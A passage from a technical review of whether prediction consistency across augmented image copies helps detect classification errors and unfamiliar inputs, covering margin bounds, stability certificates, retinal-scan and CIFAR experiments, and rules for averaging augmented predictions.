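The operations are useful only if they don't change an image's correct class. To check this, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, classified 360 altered and 60 unaltered images without access to the original labels. Its classifications matched the original labels every time. No human raters repeated the check.

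Small changes to the pixels can change many of a network's labels. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved the images half as far from the originals as the brightness change did, but it changed 21.7% of the frozen convolutional networks' labels, compared with 2.8% for the brightness change.

The 201 evaluations cover five groups of networks, with three random seeds for each combination of network and dataset:

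- 48 runs of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Four such networks, trained on ImageNet, stayed frozen while a new last layer learned the target classes.
- 36 runs of transformers, which divide the picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. Kalita and Singh froze and adapted three of them in the same way.
- 42 runs of fourteen convolutional networks that other people had trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10 ("natively trained").
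- 39 runs of a mixed collection of thirteen networks with new last layers for CIFAR-10.
- 36 runs of small ensembles, each with five separately trained last layers on one frozen network.

The frozen networks in the first two groups classified images from CIFAR-10, STL-10, a six-class set of scene photographs, and a set of retinal scans. Their predictions on the retinal scans were often stable but wrong. Each run scored 1,000 test images and kept another 1,000 for calibration.

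Before running the attack and novelty experiments, Kalita and Singh wrote down five predictions:

1. Consistency would beat confidence on attacked images.
2. It would not beat two established novelty scores on house numbers.
3. It would not beat confidence on CIFAR-100.
4. No consistency-type score would beat confidence at detecting errors on clean images.
5. The combined score would miss some badly trained networks that a different definition of confidence deviation would expose.

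Fixing predictions in advance stops researchers from presenting whichever result looks best as the one they expected. This protection is strongest for the first three predictions, because the fourth concerns clean-image tests that may already have been under way when the predictions were fixed.

### When a label can change

Suppose class $a$ wins on the original image with logit $z_a$, and an operation changes the logits by $\Delta_a$, $\Delta_b$ and so on. Another class $b$ can overtake $a$ only if $z_b + \Delta_b \geq z_a + \Delta_a$, which rearranges to

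$$z_a - z_b \leq \Delta_b - \Delta_a$$

The left side is at least as large as the margin $\gamma$, since the margin is the gap to the closest rival. To limit the right side, note that $(\Delta_b - \Delta_a)^2 + (\Delta_b + \Delta_a)^2 = 2(\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2)$. Neither square on the left can be negative, so $(\Delta_b - \Delta_a)^2$ is at most $2(\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2)$. Writing $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ for the size of the whole logit change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all classes), a label can change only if

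$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

Suppose an image has logits 5.0 for cat and 3.0 for fox, and a blur shifts them by −1.2 and +0.9. The new logits are 3.8 and 3.9, so the label changes to fox. The shift has size $\sqrt{1.44 + 0.81} = 1.5$, and a shift of that size can reduce the margin between the two logits by at most √2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.12, which is more than the original margin of 2.0. If the logits had been 5.0 and 2.0, the margin would have been 3.0, and no shift of size 1.5 could have changed the label. The same blur would give 3.8 and 2.9, and the most harmful shift, which lowers cat and raises fox by 1.06 each, would give 3.94 and 3.06.

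A small margin makes a change of prediction possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the direction of the shift matters as well as its size. If the blur had shifted the first image's logits by −1.2 and −0.9, the size of the shift would again be 1.5, but cat would still have the higher logit, 3.8 to 2.1.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) had already used the inequality in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter its label. Their version requires a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how far the logits can move for a given change in the pixels. Such limits tend to be loose, and for an ordinarily trained network theirs was about 40 times their estimate of the true value. Kalita and Singh avoid this problem by running the network on the copies and measuring the logit change directly.

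The same reasoning applies when the input does not change. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) studies text classifiers whose answers to identical text vary with the conditions in which the software runs, such as its numerical precision. It proves that if no logit moves by more than $\epsilon$, the label can change only when the margin is at most $2\epsilon$. In its experiments, label changes were also concentrated among texts with small margins.

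Measuring a copy's logit change also gives its label, so the inequality adds nothing about copies already processed. It is useful because it separates the two causes of instability, a small margin and a large logit change. Only the logit change requires the copies, since the margin is computed from the original image.

### What the copies would have to add

Two photographs can both have logits of 5.0 and 3.0, even though the network is right about one and wrong about the other. Any score computed only from those logits will be the same for both. Augmented copies can help distinguish the two only if the augmentations tend to change the logits of correct and incorrect predictions differently.

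Kalita and Singh state this as a redundancy condition. Suppose that, among images with the same original logits, the logit changes under the six operations are independent of whether the prediction is correct. Then, given those logits, label stability and confidence deviation don't change the probability that the prediction is correct, and no score that includes them can have a higher AUROC than the best possible score based on the original logits alone.

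The comparison is with the best possible score from the original logits, which may not be confidence. Even if the condition holds, a consistency score could beat confidence by making better use of the information in those logits. If the condition fails, the copies contain extra information, but a particular score may not capture it. Researchers can only find out whether the condition holds by measuring it.

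### A certificate that the label will not change

The inequality also allows a calibration procedure like iDECODe's, except that it predicts stability instead of detecting unfamiliar images.

1. Run the network on 1,000 familiar calibration images and all their copies. For each image, record √2 times the largest logit change. This step needs no correct labels.
2. Find a cutoff that about 95% of these values do not exceed.
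3. Run the network once on a new image, and certify the image if its margin is above the cutoff.

A certified image can change its label under one of the operations only if √2 times its logit change is at least as large as its margin, and therefore above the cutoff. For an image from the same source as the calibration images, √2 times the logit change exceeds the cutoff at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee held in all 84 runs with frozen networks. With the 5% limit, the procedure certified 23.2% of images, and 0.02% of all images were both certified and unstable, or roughly one in a thousand certified images. The networks classified 98.9% of certified images correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest.

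These figures are less impressive than they look. The 5% limit applies to images that are both certified and unstable, as a share of all images. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the procedure certified only 1.2% of images, so this share couldn't have reached 5% even if every certified label had changed. The copies don't explain the high accuracy of certified images either, because the procedure certifies images whose original margin exceeds a threshold, and images with wide margins are more often classified correctly anyway.

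The certificate also provides little assurance about unfamiliar images, since the calibration images are all familiar. A street sign that the network classifies as a cat by a wide margin would be certified, but corrupted images usually are not, because their margins are smaller. In runs where the procedure certified between 0.1% and 3.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it certified 0.02% to 0.8% of the corrupted ones.

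### Detecting errors on clean images

The table gives the average AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions.

| Networks | Confidence | Margin | Combined score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Natively trained, CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed collection | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
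| Small ensembles | 0.851 | | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Kalita and Singh found that the combined score did worse than confidence in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the deficit was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073) and appeared in all sixteen combinations of network and dataset. The combined score did better than confidence in only nine of the 78 runs with transformers and natively trained networks. Six of those were transformer runs on STL-10, where it still did worse than the margin.

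Label stability produces many ties. On STL-10, the label-change rates of the six operations add up to about 14%, so at least 86% of images keep their label on every copy. These images all score 6/6, so label stability can't separate the mistakes among them from the correct predictions. Confidence deviation breaks the ties, so the combined score does better. But other definitions of confidence deviation didn't close the gap. The best, which rescales the deviation to run from 0 to 1, reached 0.833.

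Consistency should be most useful for confident mistakes, like the ones Bahat and Shakhnarovich illustrated in 2018. Kalita and Singh tested this by keeping only predictions with at least 0.90 confidence, about 600 images per run, of which 15 were wrong. Label stability was no better than guessing on these predictions, with an AUROC of 0.508. The combined score reached 0.692 and the margin 0.773.

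Adding label stability to a statistical model that predicted errors from confidence and margin raised the AUROC by 0.001, and adding both label stability and confidence deviation lowered it by 0.001.

Confidence is hard to beat with other methods too. Dividing the logits by a constant before softmax, a common way to make confidence more realistic, left the AUROC at 0.876. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains that such rescaling rarely changes the order in which a system accepts predictions, and a better score has to change that order. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compares nine scores across six types of medical imaging, and none consistently beat plain confidence.

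### Comparing images with the same margin

To test the redundancy condition, Kalita and Singh sorted the images of each frozen run into ten groups by margin. Within each group that had at least five correct and five wrong predictions, they checked whether the operations changed the logits more for the wrong predictions. The AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance, and it exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. Across all images, the size of the logit change was almost unrelated to the margin.

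On clean images, correct and wrong predictions move by similar amounts under augmentation. The wrong ones change label more often because they tend to have smaller margins, which can already be measured from a single run of the network.

The 2018 detector is harder to fit with this account because the copies did add information there. On STL-10, adding their logits raised its AUROC for errors by 0.033 over the same detector with only the original's logits. That detector used five logits from every copy, so it could learn from the direction of each change. The equal-margin test measures only the average size of the change. It treats a shift of −1.2 and +0.9 the same as a shift of −1.2 and −0.9, although the first narrows the gap between cat and fox far more. The 2018 classifier also made far more mistakes on STL-10 than Kalita and Singh's networks. Their result rules out the size of the logit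 change as a useful signal on their networks, but a detector trained on the full logits might still benefit from the direction.

### Averaging compared with agreement

One score based on copies, their mean confidence, did beat ordinary confidence on the natively trained networks, reaching 0.939 against 0.920. The combined score reached 0.904. This contradicted Kalita and Singh's prediction that no consistency-type score would beat confidence on clean images. They explain that averaging combines several views into one estimate, while agreement measures only how much the views differ.

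The averaging used mirror images and two-pixel shifts, while the other two scores used the six mild operations, so the choice of copies may account for part of the gap. The mixed collection of networks gives a fairer comparison, because there Kalita and Singh computed both mean confidence and agreement from test-time augmentation. Mean confidence reached 0.865 and agreement 0.742. Averaging was again much better than agreement, but this time it only equalled plain confidence.

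The redundancy condition also applies to averaging, because an average over copies depends on the original logits and on how the operations change them. If those changes carried no information about correctness, averaging could beat confidence only by making better use of the original logits. But the margin, another score computed from the original alone, reached only 0.921 on the natively trained networks. It therefore seems more likely that flips and small shifts added information about those predictions, and that counting label changes lost most of it.

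Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, had already replaced their learned detector with an average. Their revised score is the probability of the class predicted for the original image, averaged over the original and the copies. Image B in the toy example, with 0.90 for cat on the original and an average of 0.50 over the five copies, would score 0.57. The method needs no training, and they report that it detected errors better than existing methods on datasets from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

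Ensembles show a similar contrast for unfamiliar images. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks on ImageNet from different random starting points and compared their answers on 200 familiar classes and nine unfamiliar sets. Disagreement between the networks, which many researchers had expected to be higher on unfamiliar images, reached an average AUROC of 0.835 as a novelty score, below the 0.860 for the entropy of a single network. Averaging the entropy over the five networks gave 0.881. FPR95 was 79% for disagreement, 62% for single-network entropy and 57% for average entropy.

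According to Xia and Bouganis, the failure occurs because networks can disagree strongly only if each is confident in a different answer. On most unfamiliar images, each network is unsure, so their probabilities look alike and the disagreement is small. The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement was the best score. Its images were chosen because a trained network was confident about them.

### House numbers and CIFAR-100

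For novelty detection, Kalita and Singh tested the fourteen natively trained CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 house numbers from SVHN and 1,000 images from CIFAR-100. The table includes three further scores. Energy combines all the logits without converting them to probabilities. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. Feature drift is how far this representation moves under the six operations.

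| Score (AUROC) | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Energy | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Combined score, all six operations | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Combined score, noise only | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Label stability | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Feature drift | 0.768 | 0.811 |

Label stability tests most directly whether unstable answers reveal unfamiliar inputs. Its scores of 0.684 and 0.725 are clearly better than guessing, so the networks change their labels more often on unfamiliar images. But it scores far below confidence, which needs one run of the network instead of seven. The combined score is also lower than confidence on both sets, though by only 0.009 on CIFAR-100. Both results match the predictions Kalita and Singh had fixed in advance.

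In the endoscopy study, Pokhrel and colleagues suggested that augmentation moves abnormal images further in feature space, but they did not measure this drift. The 2026 test did, and unfamiliar images tended to move further than familiar ones. Again, drift was a weaker guide to novelty than confidence was.

The score from noise alone beat confidence on house numbers in 39 of 42 runs, which is unlikely to be an accident of sampling for these networks and this dataset. But nobody had predicted that noise would be the best of the six operations, and its advantage disappears on CIFAR-100. Noisy copies were also among the least useful in the CoVer experiments, though those experiments used harsher noise and a different score.

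Other detectors can improve on confidence by at least as much with a single run. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.915 for confidence on SVHN and 0.945 for ViM, which adds information from the internal representation. On CIFAR-100, confidence reached 0.872 and a score based on the nearest training images reached 0.897. These gains of 0.030 and 0.025 are larger than the 0.020 that Kalita and Singh got from noisy copies, though they used different networks, so the absolute values aren't comparable.

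The same comparison shows that it is risky to judge a detector on two unfamiliar sets. ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues that alters images slightly to raise the network's confidence, scored 0.952 on handwritten digits, against 0.926 for plain confidence. On house numbers it scored 0.846, against 0.915. Although both sets consist of digits, an engineer who tested only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

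Kalita and Singh also don't report novelty-detection results for mean confidence over copies, their best score for detecting errors. The evidence that averaging helps on unfamiliar images comes mainly from CoVer.

### Where consistency helped: noisy images

Consistency did better on images of familiar classes with added noise. Kalita and Singh tested the fourteen natively trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, a standard collection of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. On average, the combined score detected errors slightly less well than confidence, at 0.828 against 0.835. It outperformed the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four noise corruptions but was about 0.04 worse on blurred images.

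The consistency measures added more to ordinary confidence on corruptions where the network was more overconfident, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the 19 corruptions. On the noise corruptions, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 38 percentage points.

Blur was the most useful single operation on noisy images, where a score based on the blurred copy alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. Suppose two noisy photographs both have logits of 5.0 for cat and 3.0 for fox. In one, the high cat logit comes from the animal, and in the other from a chance pattern in the noise. A light blur removes some of the noise, so the cat logit should stay high in the first photograph and fall in the second. The two images have identical original logits but respond differently, so the redundancy condition fails. It can fail similarly for attacked images, whose confidence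 an attacker has deliberately raised.

The difficulty is that an engineer needs to know in advance that the images will be noisy. Kalita and Singh trained a model to predict errors from both confidence and consistency. The table shows how much the consistency measures added on noisy images, depending on the model's training data.

| Training images for the combined model | Gain in AUROC on noise |
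|---|---|
| The same noise corruption, with correct labels | +0.13 |
| Corruptions including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| All families of corruption except noise | +0.002 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |

A change of label after blurring is a warning when the image is noisy. On a clean image it mostly reflects a small margin, and on an already blurred image it may reflect further loss of detail. A model trained without noisy images has no basis for giving the warning extra weight. Conversely, a model trained on other corruptions and tested on blur did 0.046 worse with the consistency measures than without them.

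Consistency was also poor at detecting changed conditions. Kalita and Singh chose a detection threshold on some corruptions and tested it on others, measuring the average accuracy on clean and corrupted data. Confidence reached 0.94, the margin 0.91 and the combined score 0.72.

### Seven runs per image and mostly small pictures

The combined score needs seven runs of the network. On a laptop graphics card, these took between 7.9 and 15.2 times as long as a single run, depending on the network. For error detection on clean images, the combined score gave a worse ranking than the first run alone.

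Consistency became worse at detecting errors when Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six operations in five steps. Its AUROC on the natively trained networks fell from 0.903 to 0.755, probably because strong changes also disturb correct predictions. They did not report this test for novelty, and the CoVer results suggest that moderately harsh changes in contrast or fog can help detect novel inputs when a detector averages confidence.

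Consistency can also fail to detect a badly trained network. One last layer, trained for only 50 steps, was 79% accurate but had an average confidence of 0.26. Its low confidence hardly changed under the operations, so its consistency score was almost as good as a fully trained layer's. The alternative definitions of confidence deviation also failed to detect this layer, but they did detect layers that randomly ignored part of their input, so the fifth prediction was only half right.

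Most of the test images were small, from 28×28 pixels for the retinal scans to 150×150 for the scenes. The study used ImageNet-trained networks only as frozen feature extractors and tested novelty only on 32×32-pixel images. It also used existing natively trained networks, so the three seeds varied the test images and the noise but not the training.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) found a similar overlap with confidence at ImageNet scale, using the distance between an image's internal representation and those of training images. Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of all classes raised the AUROC for errors by 5.6 percentage points, but that advantage shrank to about 0.2 points once the measure was combined with confidence. The part of the representation that the class scores mostly ignore still helped. On average over corrupted and unusual images, their detector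 improved on confidence by 0.001 with a network whose confidence was already good, and by 0.009 with one whose confidence was weaker. They didn't use altered copies, so their experiments can't show whether a consistency score would behave the same way on large photographs. The closest available comparison is the 2018 detector's gain of 0.009 from five copies on ImageNet, which required six runs of the classifier, while Shin and Kim's detector needs one.

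## Stable but wrong predictions: retinal scans

The clearest example of stable mistakes in the 2026 test comes from retinal scans. In *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) built this dataset, OCTMNIST, from 109,309 existing cross-sectional scans of the retina. They shrank each scan to 28×28 pixels and kept its diagnosis as the label. Most scans are normal or show new blood vessels growing beneath the retina. The others show diabetic swelling or drusen, which are small deposits under the retina.

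The networks were trained on all four classes, so every scan they mislabelled belonged to a class they had seen in training. Kalita and Singh found that their seven frozen networks labelled only 57% to 66% of the test scans correctly, but had average consistency scores between 0.93 and 0.95. On STL-10, the same networks were 95% to 98% accurate and scored 0.97 to 0.99. Accuracy was at least 29 percentage points lower on the scans, while consistency was only about 0.04 lower.

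Kalita and Singh define the consistency-accuracy gap as accuracy minus the average consistency score, which for ResNet-18 is 0.629 − 0.930 = −0.301. The two numbers measure different things, so a gap of zero has no special meaning, but a large negative gap shows that many mistakes were stable. ResNet-18 changed its label on 8.7% of the copies and mislabelled 37.1% of the scans. Even if every change had been on a copy of a mislabelled scan, the network would still have kept the wrong label on about 77% of those scans' copies.

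One of the six operations, a rotation of two degrees, left the images unchanged. In a 28×28 image, it moves even the corner pixels by less than half a pixel in each direction, and rounding to the nearest pixel puts them back. Without the rotated copy, the convolutional networks' average label stability would have been about 0.91 instead of 0.92. The other operations had an effect, with noise changing 22% of the labels and blur changing 15%.

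Label stability was a poor indicator of which labels were wrong. For the convolutional networks, it detected errors with an AUROC of 0.616, compared with 0.693 for the combined score and 0.778 for confidence.

### Adapting the network to the scans

One possible cause is that the frozen networks learned their features from everyday photographs, which look very different from retinal scans. If so, adapting the networks to the scans should close the gap. Kalita and Singh tried this, and the table shows their results. The validation scans are a separate set from the same collection.

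| Network and training | Accuracy | Consistency score | Gap, test scans | Gap, validation scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, new last layer, 5 epochs | 0.629 | 0.930 | −0.301 | −0.128 |
| ResNet-18, new last layer, up to 30 epochs | 0.622 | 0.931 | −0.310 | −0.124 |
| ResNet-18, all layers fine-tuned | 0.742 | 0.898 | −0.156 | −0.021 |
| ResNet-18, trained only on retinal scans | 0.753 | 0.959 | −0.206 | −0.078 |
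| MobileNetV2, new last layer, 5 epochs | 0.651 | 0.932 | −0.281 | −0.098 |
| MobileNetV2, all layers fine-tuned | 0.739 | 0.862 | −0.123 | +0.002 |

Training the last layer for longer changed nothing. Fine-tuning all the layers cut ResNet-18's gap roughly in half, mostly by making the network more accurate. MobileNetV2's gap shrank by a similar amount, but nearly half of that reduction came from a lower consistency score. A smaller gap can therefore mean that a network has become less stable, which is not an improvement in itself.

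The network trained only on retinal scans had learned no features from photographs, and its gap was still −0.206. Kalita and Singh also compared it with the frozen network at equal accuracy, using the point in its training when it was 62% accurate. Its gap there was −0.331, slightly larger than the frozen network's −0.308. The comparison uses a single point from each training run, so a mismatch between photographs and scans may still contribute to the gap. Because graphics memory was limited, the fine-tuned networks trained on 20,000 of the 97,477 available scans, and more data might have narrowed the gap further.

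### Class frequencies

The gap was much smaller on the validation scans, which have the same mix of classes as the training scans: 47.2% normal, 34.4% new blood vessels, 10.5% diabetic swelling and 8.0% drusen. The test set contains 250 scans of each of these four classes, so drusen are three times as common there as in training.

The frozen ResNet-18 had a recall of only 12% on drusen scans, recognising about 30 of the 250. Full fine-tuning raised recall to 33%. The wrong labels on drusen scans were as stable as any others.

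Class frequencies can explain both the mistakes and their stability. An ideally trained classifier combines how well an image fits each class with how common the class was in training. Its logit for class $k$ is, up to a constant shared by all classes,

$$z_k = \ln p(x \mid k) + \ln \pi_k$$

where $p(x \mid k)$ is the probability of seeing image $x$ if the class is $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the training data. In the retinal data, "normal" has a head start over drusen of ln(0.472/0.080), or about 1.77. If a scan's appearance favours drusen by 0.90, the network still labels it normal, with a margin of 0.87. Blurring the scan or adding noise can change how well it fits each class, but the head start is the same for every copy.

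If the class frequencies at test time are known, an engineer can correct for them by adding $\ln \pi_k^{\text{test}} - \ln \pi_k^{\text{train}}$ to each logit. This adds 1.14 to the drusen logit and subtracts 0.64 from the normal logit, which gives the scan in the example the right label. The correction assumes that scans of each class look the same in both sets and that only the proportions differ.

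Kalita and Singh applied the correction to 33 runs with convolutional networks, including the frozen, fine-tuned and retina-only ones. The average gap shrank from −0.264 to −0.162, and drusen recall rose from 14% to 53%. A clinic would not usually know the frequencies among its future patients, so Kalita and Singh also estimated them from the network's outputs on unlabelled test scans. With these estimates, the average gap shrank only to −0.224.

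The small gap on the validation scans is weaker evidence for this explanation, because the network may have trained on other scans from the same patients, which could make the validation scans easier. According to *Iterative Misclassification Error Training (IMET)* (2025), the collection comes from 4,686 patients, or about 23 scans each. Yang and colleagues used a tenth of the original training scans as the validation set, and they mention separating patients only for other datasets. If they split the retinal set scan by scan, many validation scans would come from patients who are also in the training set.

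An experiment on CIFAR-10 avoids this problem. Kalita and Singh trained only the last layer of a ResNet-18, keeping the other layers frozen. They removed most of the bird and cat photographs from the training data, then tested the network on a balanced set.

| Bird and cat images kept | Accuracy | Recall, birds and cats | Label stability, birds and cats | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
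| 100% | 0.863 | 77% | 0.87 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 0.821 | 48% | 0.81 | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 0.749 | 9% | 0.82 | −0.175 | −0.083 |

When training kept only 2% of the bird and cat images, the network mislabelled 91% of birds and cats at test time, but its predictions for them stayed the same on 82% of the augmented copies. Rare classes alone can therefore produce stable mistakes. The correction removed about 80% of the added gap in this experiment, twice the share it removed on the retinal scans.

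Most of the retinal gap therefore remains unexplained. Shrinking the scans from at least 277 pixels on each side to 28 might contribute. If this erased the detail that distinguishes drusen, none of the altered copies could restore it, and the mistake would persist on all of them. Kalita and Singh did not test this.

A novelty detector also cannot detect a change in class frequencies. If a clinic has more drusen patients than the training hospital, each of its scans is still in-distribution. Its doctors would discover the problem by checking recall for each class, which requires labelled scans.

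### A last layer with hardly any training

A network can also score well on consistency because its outputs barely respond to anything. Kalita and Singh showed this with a barely trained last layer on the internal features of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The table compares that layer with a fully trained one and with two that use dropout, which randomly ignores part of a layer's input and normally runs only during training.

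| Last layer | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Label stability | Combined consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.943 | 0.955 |
| Trained for 50 steps | 0.793 | 0.255 | 0.909 | 0.945 |
| Dropout of 50% | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.819 | 0.843 |
| Dropout of 90% | 0.429 | 0.508 | 0.249 | 0.477 |

The barely trained layer's average confidence was not far above 0.10, the value for an even spread over ten classes. The formula for the score implies that this layer's confidence changed by about 0.019 per copy on average, compared with 0.033 for the fully trained layer.

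Small logits can improve a network's consistency score by compressing its outputs. Suppose the toy network gives a photograph logits of 3.1, 0.4 and 0 for cat, fox and dog, and a light blur lowers the cat logit to 2.0. Confidence in cat falls from 0.90 to 0.75. If all the logits were a tenth as large, it would fall only from 0.40 to 0.37. The label is cat in every case, and the smaller drop is due only to the scale of the logits.

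This layer's labels were mostly right, so its high label stability was not misleading. Consistency scores can mislead an engineer who uses them to compare two networks, or who takes a score of 0.945 as evidence of proper training. The difference between accuracy and average confidence, 0.54 here, exposes the problem, but computing it requires labelled images.

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* reports the more extreme result that untrained networks with random weights can be more invariant than trained ones. The paper also warns that apparent invariance on images from a completely different domain may be mere insensitivity.

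### Stability far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common kind of network becomes almost certain of its answer far from its training data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network consists of finitely many linear functions, each applying in its own region of the input space. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that extends forever, where a single linear function applies.

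Suppose that in this region the logits for an input multiplied by $\alpha$ are $0.4\alpha + 1$ for cat and $0.1\alpha + 2$ for fox. Cat leads by 2 when $\alpha$ is 10 and by 29 when $\alpha$ is 100, where confidence is practically 1. The proof covers almost every direction, if no two classes have the same slopes.

The same arithmetic makes the label stable. Within the region, noise of a fixed size shifts the logits by the same amount wherever the input is, but the margin keeps growing as the input moves farther out, so beyond some point the noise can't change the label. Brightening the input by 10%, which multiplies it by 1.1, widens the margin further. An input that looks nothing like the training data would then pass a test of both confidence and consistency.

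Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image therefore can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. They still measured the same tendency in milder form. A CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise.

Training the network to assign equal probability to every class on noise images cut its confidence on images of house numbers to 0.26 but left its confidence on CIFAR-100 images at 0.76. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class can rule out arbitrarily high confidence.

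In more recent experiments on eight datasets, by contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' outputs tend to approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. Their paper, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reports that this constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without the input, which for a classifier is the training frequency of each class. Their measurements suggest that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so terms that don't depend on the input dominate the output. They found exceptions, including images altered by adversarial attacks.

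The effect of this pattern on stability would depend on the training data. With balanced classes, as in CIFAR-10, the constant gives every class the same probability, so a slight alteration could easily change the label. With the retinal training data, it gives 47% to "normal" and 34% to new blood vessels. A scan that has little effect on the network would tend to get the label "normal" on every copy, with a confidence of about 0.47. The low confidence would be a warning despite the perfect agreement. Kalita and Singh did not measure whether this happened in the retinal experiments.

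### Training on the same operations

The 2019 detector of Bahat and colleagues caught errors about as well on a classifier trained with flipped images as on one trained without them. They took this to suggest that the detector works regardless of the augmentations used in training. Engineers often train networks on flipped or shifted images, which might be expected to make the same operations useless at test time. But the conclusion is broad for a test of one operation on two classifiers, and they give no figures for the comparison. The result also concerns errors rather than unfamiliar images.

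Studies of what networks learn from augmentation make the result plausible. In *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (2019), a network trained on augmented images had internal representations no more invariant than the raw pixels. Adding a training objective that rewards similarity made the representations more invariant without hurting accuracy.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* shows that the effect of a one-pixel shift depends on how the images are prepared. The shift changed a ResNet-50's label for 6% of photographs cropped as in training, but for 20% of those shrunk and placed on a black background.

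*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly as the data drifted from digits towards clothing. Networks trained with an explicit penalty for changing their outputs stayed invariant under the same drift. Adding such a penalty to make a network more robust may therefore remove the instability that a consistency detector relies on.

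Research has also examined how training affects novelty detection more generally, but with other scores. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) compared two versions of the standard ImageNet networks in a widely used software library. The newer training recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 4 percentage points but lowered its novelty-detection AUROC by about 0.12.

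Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, and mixup, which blends two images along with their labels, caused most of the damage. Both lowered the highest logit more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which brought the two groups closer together. Augmentations that alter only the image, such as erasing a patch or changing its brightness, had little effect. A score based on the distance to the nearest training image changed by at most 0.01 under any of the techniques.

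*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. Novelty detection improved as network accuracy rose to that of the standard network, then declined slightly. The particular pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of either one alone.

Neither study includes a score that compares predictions across altered copies, so they don't show how training recipes affect consistency detectors. The barely trained layer suggests that label smoothing and mixup could raise the combined consistency score even if the labels were no more stable, because they reduce the highest logits, which could make confidence change less between copies.

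## When averaging and voting make predictions worse: small medical images

In Kalita and Singh's tests, averaging over flipped and shifted copies gave a better confidence score than counting label changes. Engineers more often average predictions over copies to get a better label. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, cite a 2012 ImageNet network that averaged its probabilities over ten crops of each photograph, some of them mirrored. But averaging can also make labels worse. The clearest case is a 2026 study of small medical images. It also matters for novelty detection, because copies that cause a classifier to mislabel an image can also distort a consistency score.

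### Rules for combining copies

An engineer can combine the network's outputs in several ways:

- The mean probability averages each class's probability over the copies and picks the highest.
- A majority vote counts each copy's label and ignores the probabilities.
- A confidence-weighted mean multiplies each copy's probabilities by that copy's highest probability before averaging, so hesitant copies count for less.
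- Logit averaging averages the raw scores and applies softmax afterwards.
- Learned weights give each copy its own multiplier, fitted on labelled images.

The rules can disagree. In this invented example, the toy network processes an original photograph and two copies.

| | Cat | Fox | Dog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | cat |
| Mirrored | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | fox |
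| Cropped | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | fox |
| Majority vote | 1 vote | 2 votes | 0 votes | fox |
| Mean probability | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 | cat |
| Confidence-weighted mean | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.25 | cat |
| Logit averaging | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.41 | dog |

One very confident output outweighs two hesitant ones in the mean, whereas a vote counts each output equally. Averaging logits ranks the classes by the product of their probabilities across the copies, so a class needs some support from every copy. Dog has that support, but fox loses because its probability on the original is only 0.01. *StableTTA* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) shows a similar three-way split and finds that the rules disagree more often when the copies' logits are far apart.

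### When averaging cancels errors

The usual argument for averaging is that random errors cancel. Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, works this out for squared error. If $\epsilon_i$ is the error on copy $i$ of $m$, then

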